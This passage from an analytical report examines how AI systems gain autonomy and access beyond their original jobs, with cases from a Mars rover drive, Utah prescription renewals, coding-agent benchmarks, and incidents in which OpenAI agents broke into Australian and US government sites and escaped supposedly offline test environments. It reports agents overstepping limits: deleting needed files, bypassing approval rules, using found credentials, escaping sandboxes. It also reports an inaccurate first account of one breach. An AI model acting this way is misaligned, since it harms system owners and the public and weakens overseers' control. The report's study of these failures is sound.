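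Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers used Claude to plan a route for the Perseverance rover. They gave Claude Code data and advice from their years of driving the rover. Claude examined images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. The engineers ran the plan through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, then reviewed it themselves and sent it to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

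The two accounts don't quite match. JPL writes that the AI made the route "without the input of human route planners", using the same images and data as they do. Anthropic reports that the drivers made minor changes, such as splitting the route more finely in one narrow corridor after looking at ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and less flattering to its own product.

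Claude produced a file, and people decided whether to send it to the rover. Claude itself never had a connection to the rover, which already had its own navigation software to steer around obstacles between waypoints. By the definitions in this report, Claude gained some access to NASA's data and planning tools but very little autonomy. It could probably have written a rough plan earlier if somebody had given it the same material.

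The engineers estimate that Claude could cut planning time in half, which would be a good reason to use it again, but politics may have interrupted the work. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Mars drives among the affected projects. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. The article names two NASA chatbots that used Claude but doesn't mention the rover work. The exclusion still in force late in the year didn't cover NASA, so the agency may have been free to continue.

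### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, the world's largest satellite operator, announced that it had acquired xAI, a leading AI developer that makes the Grok models. Elon Musk already controlled both companies. Some people took the purchase to mean that an AI would run SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

A company can own both an AI model and satellites without giving the model control of them, so common ownership doesn't show that Grok controlled any satellites. That would take evidence of a connection, such as a description of the commands Grok can send, records of it sending them, or a statement by SpaceX to a regulator.

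The best-known link between the two businesses was a much more modest one, in customer support. In July 2025, before the purchase, the Wall Street Journal reported that Grok was handling some of this work for Starlink. Starlink satellites steer themselves away from possible collisions, but they use a system that SpaceX introduced before xAI existed. They made about 50,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024, according to SpaceX's reports to the US communications regulator.

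Musk's stated reason for combining the companies was to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on solar power. SpaceX had just asked the regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. These satellites would carry the chips that run a model, but that would not by itself let the model steer them. Similarly, a passenger can run a program on a laptop during a flight without the program being connected to the aircraft's controls.

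The purchase does make such a connection easier to arrange, because the companies no longer have to negotiate a contract or agree on who would be liable for an accident. The combined company can decide internally, and outsiders may hear about it later or not at all.

### What grid operators let AI do

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Every few seconds, computers already instruct power stations to raise or lower their output, and protective switches disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. These systems follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. In the public examples, large grid operators use AI mostly for forecasting and office work.

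Britain's grid operator uses AI forecasts of solar power from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company. Better forecasts help because an operator that isn't sure how much power the sun and wind will supply has to keep other power stations running in reserve. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM announced a project with Google in April 2025 to speed up its review of new power stations that want to join the grid. That year, California's grid operator began piloting software that reads reports about equipment out of service and highlights what matters to its engineers, who still make the decisions.

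Owners of equipment connected to the grid sometimes let software decide how to run it. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices and decides when large batteries, including one at Hornsdale in South Australia, should charge or sell power. The battery's owner sets its limits, and the grid operator can give it instructions. This looks more like automated trading than control of the grid, since the software manages one asset within a market.

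DeepMind's success with cooling didn't lead to control of a national grid. DeepMind discussed a project with Britain's National Grid from about 2017, but the talks had ended without a deal by 2019. In the Sequoia interview, Gao still thinks balancing the grid is probably the most important thing AI could do about climate change. But the grid calls for more caution than cooling, because a mistake could cut off power to millions of people who had no part in the decision, while a data centre that gets too warm is mainly Google's problem.

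### Advice for power and water plants

In December 2025 CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. The guidance is not legally binding.

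CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) describes four principles from CISA and other agencies. First, a plant should understand the particular risks of AI and teach them to its staff. Second, before installing AI, it should ask whether the job needs it, who will hold the plant's data and what the supplier is responsible for. Third, it should test the models continually and make somebody accountable for them. Fourth, it should keep people able to oversee the AI, make sure the plant can fail safely without it, and include it in emergency plans. The agencies also say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these plants.

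CISA and its partners warn in particular about drift and about AI bypassing safety processes. Drift occurs when a model slowly becomes wrong because the plant has changed. If a waterworks uses a model to set its chlorine dose and its river becomes dirtier over several years, the model may keep recommending doses that suited the cleaner river, and no single day's error would look alarming. A model could also bypass a safety process if it is rewarded for keeping pumps running, because it could learn to avoid the conditions that trigger a shutdown without fixing the underlying fault.

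The risk of attack gives water companies another reason to be careful about what they connect AI to. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the water industry's security organisation, warned members that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. An attacker who takes over an AI system that can adjust a valve can adjust the valve too, but would gain much less from a system that only reads pressure sensors and emails an engineer about a likely leak.

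Google was already following much of this advice in 2018. Its cooling system had separate limits, an automatic fallback and an override. This was easier for Google because it employs many AI specialists and had excellent data. A small town's water company may have one engineer who understands the control system and nobody who understands the model.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve a programme in which AI can renew prescriptions. Doctronic, the company providing the AI, already had a public chatbot that gave medical advice and could refer people to a doctor. Under a 12-month agreement with the state, patients with long-term conditions can ask its AI for a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed.

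*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs, excluding those with a high risk of abuse. The AI can't start a new treatment. The state promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows their agreement, including its terms on safety and privacy.

Doctors check the AI's recommendations for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to press reports at the launch. The AI may then issue renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one first. The programme hadn't reached that stage when the first results came out, although most accounts describe it as autonomous. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," a company representative said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

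In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewing about 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. If the AI had been acting alone, those 65 patients would have received renewals that the reviewing doctors would not have approved as written. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, and doctors don't always agree with each other.

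Before the launch, Doctronic claimed its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The later 91% result measured something different, so it doesn't disprove that claim, but it is more relevant to this job. The doctors who did the reviews work with Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review.

Even a perfect result in the first phase would provide little evidence about rare harms. If doctors review 250 renewals in a class of drugs and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals. This uses the usual 95% standard: at a rate of 1.2%, the chance of finding no errors in 250 renewals is about 5%. The phased design is still much better than no review, and the company can keep checking a sample afterwards.

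One dispute is about whether the AI has too little access. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. In May, Utah examined whether it should require giving the AI access to patients' existing health records. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of the records against the often incomplete information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Records could reveal an allergy that the patient forgot to mention, but access to them would also give a private company a lot of sensitive data. The argument for more access is about making the AI safer at the same job.

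The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. By then Utah had made a second agreement, with Legion Health. This added another system and did not expand Doctronic's, though the first agreement probably made the second easier to sign. Approved medical devices face separate rules when their makers change them.

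### Who decided, and whether they could take control back

| Case | Who decided | Evidence at the time | How people can take control back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Leaders at Google and DeepMind, after operators asked | Savings and experience from the advisory version | Switch to the old rules at any time | The advisory system developed into one that acts |
| Trane buildings | Google, Trane and the building managers | Results at Google, and checks on past data | Switch to the ordinary controller | A new system using a similar method |
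| InnoCube | The university team | Simulations and a study of possible failures | Automatic shutdown, with the old controller as default | The same network, retrained, ran for longer without supervision |
| Mars rover | JPL's engineers | A simulation of each drive, and their own review | Change or reject the plan before sending it | An existing general-purpose model got a new job |
| Utah renewals | A state office and the company | The company's own tests | Doctors can reject each renewal in the first phase | A company that gave advice added a new function |

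Google's case is the clearest example of an AI system moving from advice to action. Google made that decision, owned the equipment, paid the electricity bill and would have suffered most from a failure. Utah's patients are in a different position because, although they choose to use the service, the state and the company providing it wrote the terms, and the state gave up some of its power to punish mistakes.

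In each case the evidence was mostly about ordinary performance. Operators could see within hours whether a new setting saved energy, and the Würzburg team could watch the satellite settle. Harm from a prescription may take months to appear, and the patient might have become ill anyway. This makes it harder for Utah to judge when to remove the doctors than it was for Google to judge when to stop sending emails.

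An off switch is useful only if the system can safely stop. With the AI switched off, InnoCube could drift, and Google's buildings could return to rules that had worked for years. JPL can't recall a plan once the rover has started following it, so it checks the plan first. A doctor who later finds a mistake in a 90-day prescription renewal can phone the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the tablets for weeks.

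## Can a system reach further than anyone decided?

At Google's data centres and in Utah, outsiders can name the people or office that let the AI act. But an AI system can also end up with access that nobody chose to give it. It may take on all the permissions of the person who set it up, or keep a permission after the job that needed it is finished. Several actions that the owner allows separately may add up to something the owner would have refused. All of this can happen without the AI breaking into anything, although some AI agents did break into systems in 2026.

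### Inherited permissions

An agent that an employee builds at work often runs under the employee's account, so it can open whatever the employee can open. Suppose an analyst at the grain firm has access to 40 shared folders and builds an agent to summarise crop reports, which are in two of them. The agent can read all 40, including the one with the traders' bonuses. It has this access because the firm gave it to the analyst, and nobody decided that the agent should have it too.

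People may gain access through an agent that they don't have themselves. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance, mostly about what worried them as their companies adopted more agents. One who worked in healthcare described a case in which a colleague with permission to see patients' records builds an agent and shares it. Anyone using the agent can then see the records, even without permission. Interviewees also worried about agents that exchange information with a supplier's agent, which may be connected to companies their own company has never heard of.

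Elsayed and Jones combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that violate company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records of what an agent did. These are opinions about safeguards, and the study doesn't measure how often inherited permissions have exposed anything. Elsayed and Jones both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. A company can check its own agents by looking up which accounts they use.

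Inherited access has contributed to at least one serious failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's account could evidently make the change without a second person's approval, so the rule worked only if whoever used the account knew it and followed it.

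### Old permissions and combined actions

An agent can also keep a permission it received for one part of a job after finishing that part. Rashidi (2026) calls this "lingering authority" in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. For example, a coding agent might get the password to a customer database to fix a billing fault, then still have it while redesigning the company's home page.

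The same thing can happen over months. The grain firm might give the forecaster access to its trading records in March for a single comparison, then forget to revoke the access. In October, a trader could ask the forecaster about another desk's positions and get an answer. Somebody approved the access, but only for the March comparison. Knight Capital's abandoned trading code was an earlier case of the same problem.

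Permissions can also do harm in combination, as with the forecaster that could both read growers' emails and place orders. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the same point about individually authorised actions. Suppose a firm lets an assistant report a team's average salary only if the team has more than five people, so that nobody can learn an individual's pay. A team of six earns $80,000 on average, or $480,000 in total. When a seventh person joins, the average rises to $82,000 and the total to $574,000. Anyone with both averages can work out that the new person earns $94,000.

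A program that checked each request separately would approve both averages. To catch the problem, it would have to compare every new request with all the earlier ones. The problem can also arise without anyone acting in bad faith. If a manager asks what the new hire costs, a helpful assistant might do the subtraction.

### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues read reports of real incidents to study how agents fail. They started with two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. Most of these didn't involve agents, so the researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. They found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

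Two of the researchers then checked the candidates against the original news reports. They removed 255 records because the system wasn't an agent, it had done no actual harm, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people dealing with it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. The most relevant here is "boundary violation", in which an agent accesses or does more than its users understood they had delegated.

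All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent led the work, so keeping a person involved doesn't rule any of them out. It does affect what the person can do about a failure. A user can close a chat window, but may not learn that an agent is deleting a database until it is too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues conclude that much depends on how an organisation sets up an agent, as well as on the model.

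Not all of the 695 incidents involve agents exceeding their permissions. One is a journalist's 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him. Like the stories about company chatbots, the incidents don't show how often systems fail.

The count is incomplete too. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230. Incidents that never became public would be missing from both collections. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that its own list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on what companies publish, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice. An agent broke into an Australian government website two days after Wang and colleagues copied the collections,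 and the agent's developer didn't find out until August.

### A benchmark of unrequested actions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents given a harmless request do something the user never authorised. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to a project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's example deleted the passwords.

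The full benchmark has 500 scenarios. Qu and colleagues did about 7,500 runs in total, using four coding products and six models. A program with fixed rules checked the record of each run for forbidden actions.

A separate test used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one explicitly stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running the Chinese model GLM-4.6 took no unauthorised actions when given the statement, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. When Claude Code ran Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% with the statement to 15.8% without it.

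Qu and colleagues present this mainly as a warning about testing. A benchmark that spells out the limits measures whether an agent can follow a list, but real users usually leave the agent to work out the limits for itself. For deployers, the more practical lesson may be that it is worth writing a few sentences about what is off limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) suggests that their style matters little. Agents in this benchmark received written limits, such as a ban on creating new accounts, and broke them about as often after a short casual message as after a formal document.

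But 17.1% is a poor estimate of how often coding agents overstep, because the researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the files, the style of the request and other features, as in the full benchmark, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The small set also gave unstable results. Without the statement, another model, MiniMax-M2.7, overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios in one round and 6.6% in another.

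The full benchmark gives a better picture. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action.

| Coding product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. The same Sonnet model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and 27.7% in Claude Code. Asking didn't seem to keep OpenHands from finishing its work, since it completed about 75% of its tasks and the others completed 70–74%. That comparison slightly favors OpenHands because the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

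These rates are for products running with their permission checks switched off, so they don't show what happens when a user or an automated reviewer approves each action. The true rates may also be somewhat lower. When a person re-examined 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had marked as violations were not violations, and all of these errors were in one type of scenario.

Ordinary access controls are not much help with this problem. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on agent security and found that none of those on access control dealt with unrequested actions by an agent that nobody was attacking. In the folder example, the agent needed permission to delete files to do its job, and the access control had no information about which files the user wanted to keep.

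### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a system it had no permission to use. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria.

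Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian agencies.

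| Agency | What OpenAI says its agents obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the model also wrote files | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Settings, logs and other technical information from a public mapping tool | Individuals' crime records |
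| Victorian health department | Settings and aggregate survey results, some of which may have been open to the public | Individual medical records or identifiable survey answers |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public | Anything behind its access controls |

OpenAI found these cases while reviewing old records after a more serious incident in July, when several of its models left a closed cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions that conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

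The company's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said it had waited to understand more of the facts, but its first account still seems to have been inaccurate.

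OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI would now tell affected organisations at once, even if it had only partial information, and was checking its tests back to November 2025.

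He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

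The Australian government set up a taskforce and is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would support such a law. Until one exists, the public depends largely on developers to find and admit to these breaches.

### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents over the summer at US federal websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

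In one incident, an OpenAI agent used login credentials it found online to get data from the Census Bureau, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports. The data were publicly available. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have used the credentials, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. In another incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions.

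The facts are less clear at the Department of Education. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the department's civil rights office. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys for government data in that incident, but the other accounts mention only the Census Bureau credentials. Transluce also saw suspicious activity on sites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but couldn't establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

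As far as anyone has reported, the agents got only public information from the American sites. The incidents are still evidence about how agents behave when a login is available, but the Medicare breach is much stronger evidence that an agent can gain access to something private.

### Faulty set-up or persistent models?

One explanation puts most of the blame on the people who ran the tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies' reports on their summer incidents pointed to minor operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, and to tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If this explanation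 is right, developers can prevent most such incidents by restoring the safeguards, closing the connections and setting tasks that can be solved.

The other explanation is that the models themselves played a larger part. The Medicare agent had a dull research question, not a hacking exercise, and when it failed at one agency it moved on to another. MTV Uutiset's *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä* reports that OpenAI itself describes its models as so capable and persistent that, without adequate safeguards, they can find and exploit weaknesses in many computer systems. More than 100 organisations were affected, which also seems like a lot for a few badly arranged tests.

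OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, so that number could reflect a very low failure rate. If each of 100 organisations had been affected by 1,000 runs out of 2 billion, for example, only one run in 20,000 would have gone wrong. But a developer that runs agents billions of times can expect even very rare behaviour to occur often. OpenAI also had not finished its review.

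Both conditions were probably necessary, because a model couldn't have reached the Medicare portal without an internet connection and wouldn't have reached it if it had given up after the first refusal. Qu and colleagues' results support the same view for everyday work. The product around a model made the largest difference to how often it overstepped, but the choice of model also mattered within most of the products.

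The set-up seems to explain these particular breaches better than the models' persistence does, but that persistence is why the mistakes did so much damage. With an earlier, weaker model, a connection left open by accident would usually have led to nothing worse than a wrong answer.

It isn't yet clear how well a better set-up works. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That was far sooner than the September warning, but the monitoring evidently didn't stop the agent in time.

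### Narrow jobs and general models

The Medicare agent had the narrow job of finding a spending figure, but it ran on a general and highly capable model. The model could already write programs and find its way around unfamiliar computer systems before it began researching skin medicines. Its access to Services Australia's files, however, was new. Somebody at OpenAI presumably decided that the model could use the internet, but nobody decided that it should have those files. As far as OpenAI could tell, the access was brief, since the company's review found no sign that it continued.

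A system built for one domain, such as the grain firm's wheat-only network, couldn't have taken the unrequested actions in the OpenAI cases, because those required a model that could come up with new actions. It can still have too many permissions, since inherited and forgotten permissions are a risk with any software. If an engineer runs it under an account that can change every file in the company, a fault in the surrounding software or an intruder could do a lot of damage.

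The OpenAI cases are also weak evidence about commercial products, because the models were in internal tests with fewer safeguards than customers get. They should still concern a company whose single-purpose assistant uses a similar model and has internet access. Stronger evidence would be a product with one stated job and normal safeguards getting into a system nobody had connected it to. Amazon's outage comes closer in one respect, because Kiro was working on a live service, but it got its access from an engineer's account and didn't have to break in.

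## When do systems stay narrow, and what keeps them there?

People seldom write about an AI system that keeps doing only its original job, so collections of function creep cases consist mostly of systems that widened. These collections can show how systems widen, but not how often.

Suppose companies install 1,000 narrow systems. Over five years, 100 gain access their tasks don't need, 60 lose access and 840 keep the same access. Journalists and researchers describe 50 of the systems that gained access, five of those that lost it and none of those whose access stayed the same. Someone who read all 55 accounts would find that 91% of the systems described had gained access, compared with 10% of all the systems installed.

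Accounts of withdrawn access have the same weakness, because a company may have to announce that it is closing a large programme, but nobody reports it when an administrator cancels a password. The known withdrawals show that access can shrink, and sometimes why, but not how often.

Two people could also agree on how often AI systems gain and lose access but disagree about whether systems "tend" to widen, because "tend" could mean that gains outnumber losses or that most systems widen. If 5% of systems gained unneeded access each year and 3% lost some, gains would outnumber losses, but only about 40% of systems would have gained any after ten years.

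### Zillow and McDonald's

The American property website Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value, since 2006. In 2018 it also began buying homes to resell, and in February 2021 it announced that the Zestimate would be its opening cash offer for some of them. It closed the home-buying programme that November, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter.

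An estimate that is good enough to inform people may be a poor basis for buying. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values one at $280,000 and the other at $320,000. If the company offers to buy both at the model's price, the owner of the undervalued house will probably refuse and the other owner will accept, so the company overpays by $20,000. The model's errors cancel out on average, but the company mostly buys the houses that the model overvalues.

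Managers also seem to have made things worse. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had raised its offers above what its algorithms and analysts suggested, to buy homes faster. Zillow clearly withdrew because of financial loss, and it did so quickly because it owned the houses and the loss appeared in its own accounts within months. The Zestimate remained on the website. Zillow didn't go back to buying homes itself, and in 2022 it agreed to refer interested sellers to another buyer, Opendoor.

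In 2024, McDonald's ended a trial of an AI system, developed with IBM, that took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs. An analyst had estimated in 2022 that it got a little over 80% of orders right, against a target of 95%. At 80%, a restaurant would have to correct 200 of every 1,000 orders, so an employee would still have to listen.

McDonald's never explained its withdrawal in detail, but unreliability is the most likely cause. The company said at the time that it expected voice ordering to be part of its future, so it was rejecting one product more than voice ordering itself. Wendy's, a competitor, later expanded its own AI ordering. One company's withdrawal may therefore have little effect on how widely an industry uses AI.

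### OpenAI's pause

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. An agent in training had escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. No law required the pause, so it seems best explained by caution after a failure, although the Los Angeles Times notes that lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down.

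OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. But it has kept its most advanced models off the internet during training and says it will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

The company had good reason to keep that restriction. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it had removed many of the connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but had kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then had AI agents test the remaining services. Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, each allowing limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched its software and tightened the network. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation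 that studies AI safety, said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it decided that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. It released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore had to wait for a more capable model, but they did get one. Bloomberg also notes that the release came a few days before Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was due to sell shares to the public.

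OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more formal process. A model starts in a closed research environment, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to customers. It needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring at the research stage because it is less sure how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, the company still monitors it in most settings but relies increasingly on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

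OpenAI accepts that these reviews slow its releases. It sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it, with some oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI released a model because reviewers judged it safe enough or because the company became impatient.

### Access that firms never grant

Some organisations grant AI very little access, so they don't need to withdraw it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about using AI to build software that people have to trust. One interviewee, an architect of driver-assistance systems, works to a target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, or one in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours.

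A company with such a target could still let AI complete lines of code on an engineer's computer, because engineers can review and test the code before it goes into a car. The company would have far more trouble justifying an agent that changed the car's software by itself. Safety law and the company's caution would both favour the narrower use, and it would be hard to say which mattered more.

Bosch and colleagues rate the authority that organisations give AI on a five-level scale. They suggest that the right level depends on how well an organisation can test, contain and supervise the AI, and they don't treat a higher level as better. This hypothesis still needs to be tested. The interviewees aren't a representative sample, and a single round of interviews can't show whether a company that restricts AI today will still do so in five years.

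Keeping an AI's role narrow can also save money. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, that checking an AI's work on high-stakes tasks may cost so much that a person is the better choice. Suppose an AI can update a patient's treatment plan for $1 and a nurse can do it for $20. If a specialist must spend $25 checking each of the AI's changes, the nurse is cheaper. If better software later cut the cost of checking to $5, the AI would be cheaper, and cost would no longer be a reason to keep it from doing this task.

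Tomašev and colleagues also recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions. If an assistant can draft an email but not send it, its owner has time to correct it. So a company could safely give an agent quite a lot of access while keeping a few irreversible steps for people.

### Waymo's permits

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has expanded in stages. In California it needs approval from two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

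| Date | What Waymo could now do | What it had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Test cars on public roads near its headquarters with nobody at the wheel | Confirmation of earlier tests in similar conditions, a remote link to the cars and a plan for dealing with police |
| November 2022 | Give the public free rides with no driver | The motor vehicle department's permission and a passenger safety plan |
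| August 2023 | Charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour | A permit for commercial use and a passenger safety plan, followed by regular reports |
| March 2024 | Charge for rides in parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, including on freeways | The department's approval of the new area and an updated safety plan |

For 20 months after the last approval in the table, Waymo's own caution limited its service more than the law did. It tested freeway driving with its own employees and didn't take members of the public on freeways until November 2025.

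The evidence for expansion has become stronger as the cars have driven more miles. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. That is too few miles to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths, because American roads have about 1.3 deaths for every 100 million miles, and human drivers would average only about 0.3 over the distance studied.

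A system with a good record in one place may also have problems in another. After Waymo started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, the school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the district's stopped school buses at least 19 times in autumn 2025. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem but refused the district's request to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

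Waymo's cars gained access to more roads and passengers, and they no longer have a person at the wheel who could take over. Their capabilities hardly broadened, since they still only drive. Waymo also openly expanded the cars' job each time their access grew, so this case doesn't support the claim that systems gain more access than their purpose requires.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost access under the same Californian rules. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. That order started Cruise's withdrawal. The company later returned to some roads elsewhere with people at the wheel, but General Motors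 stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, partly because of its cost.

### Intended purpose in European law

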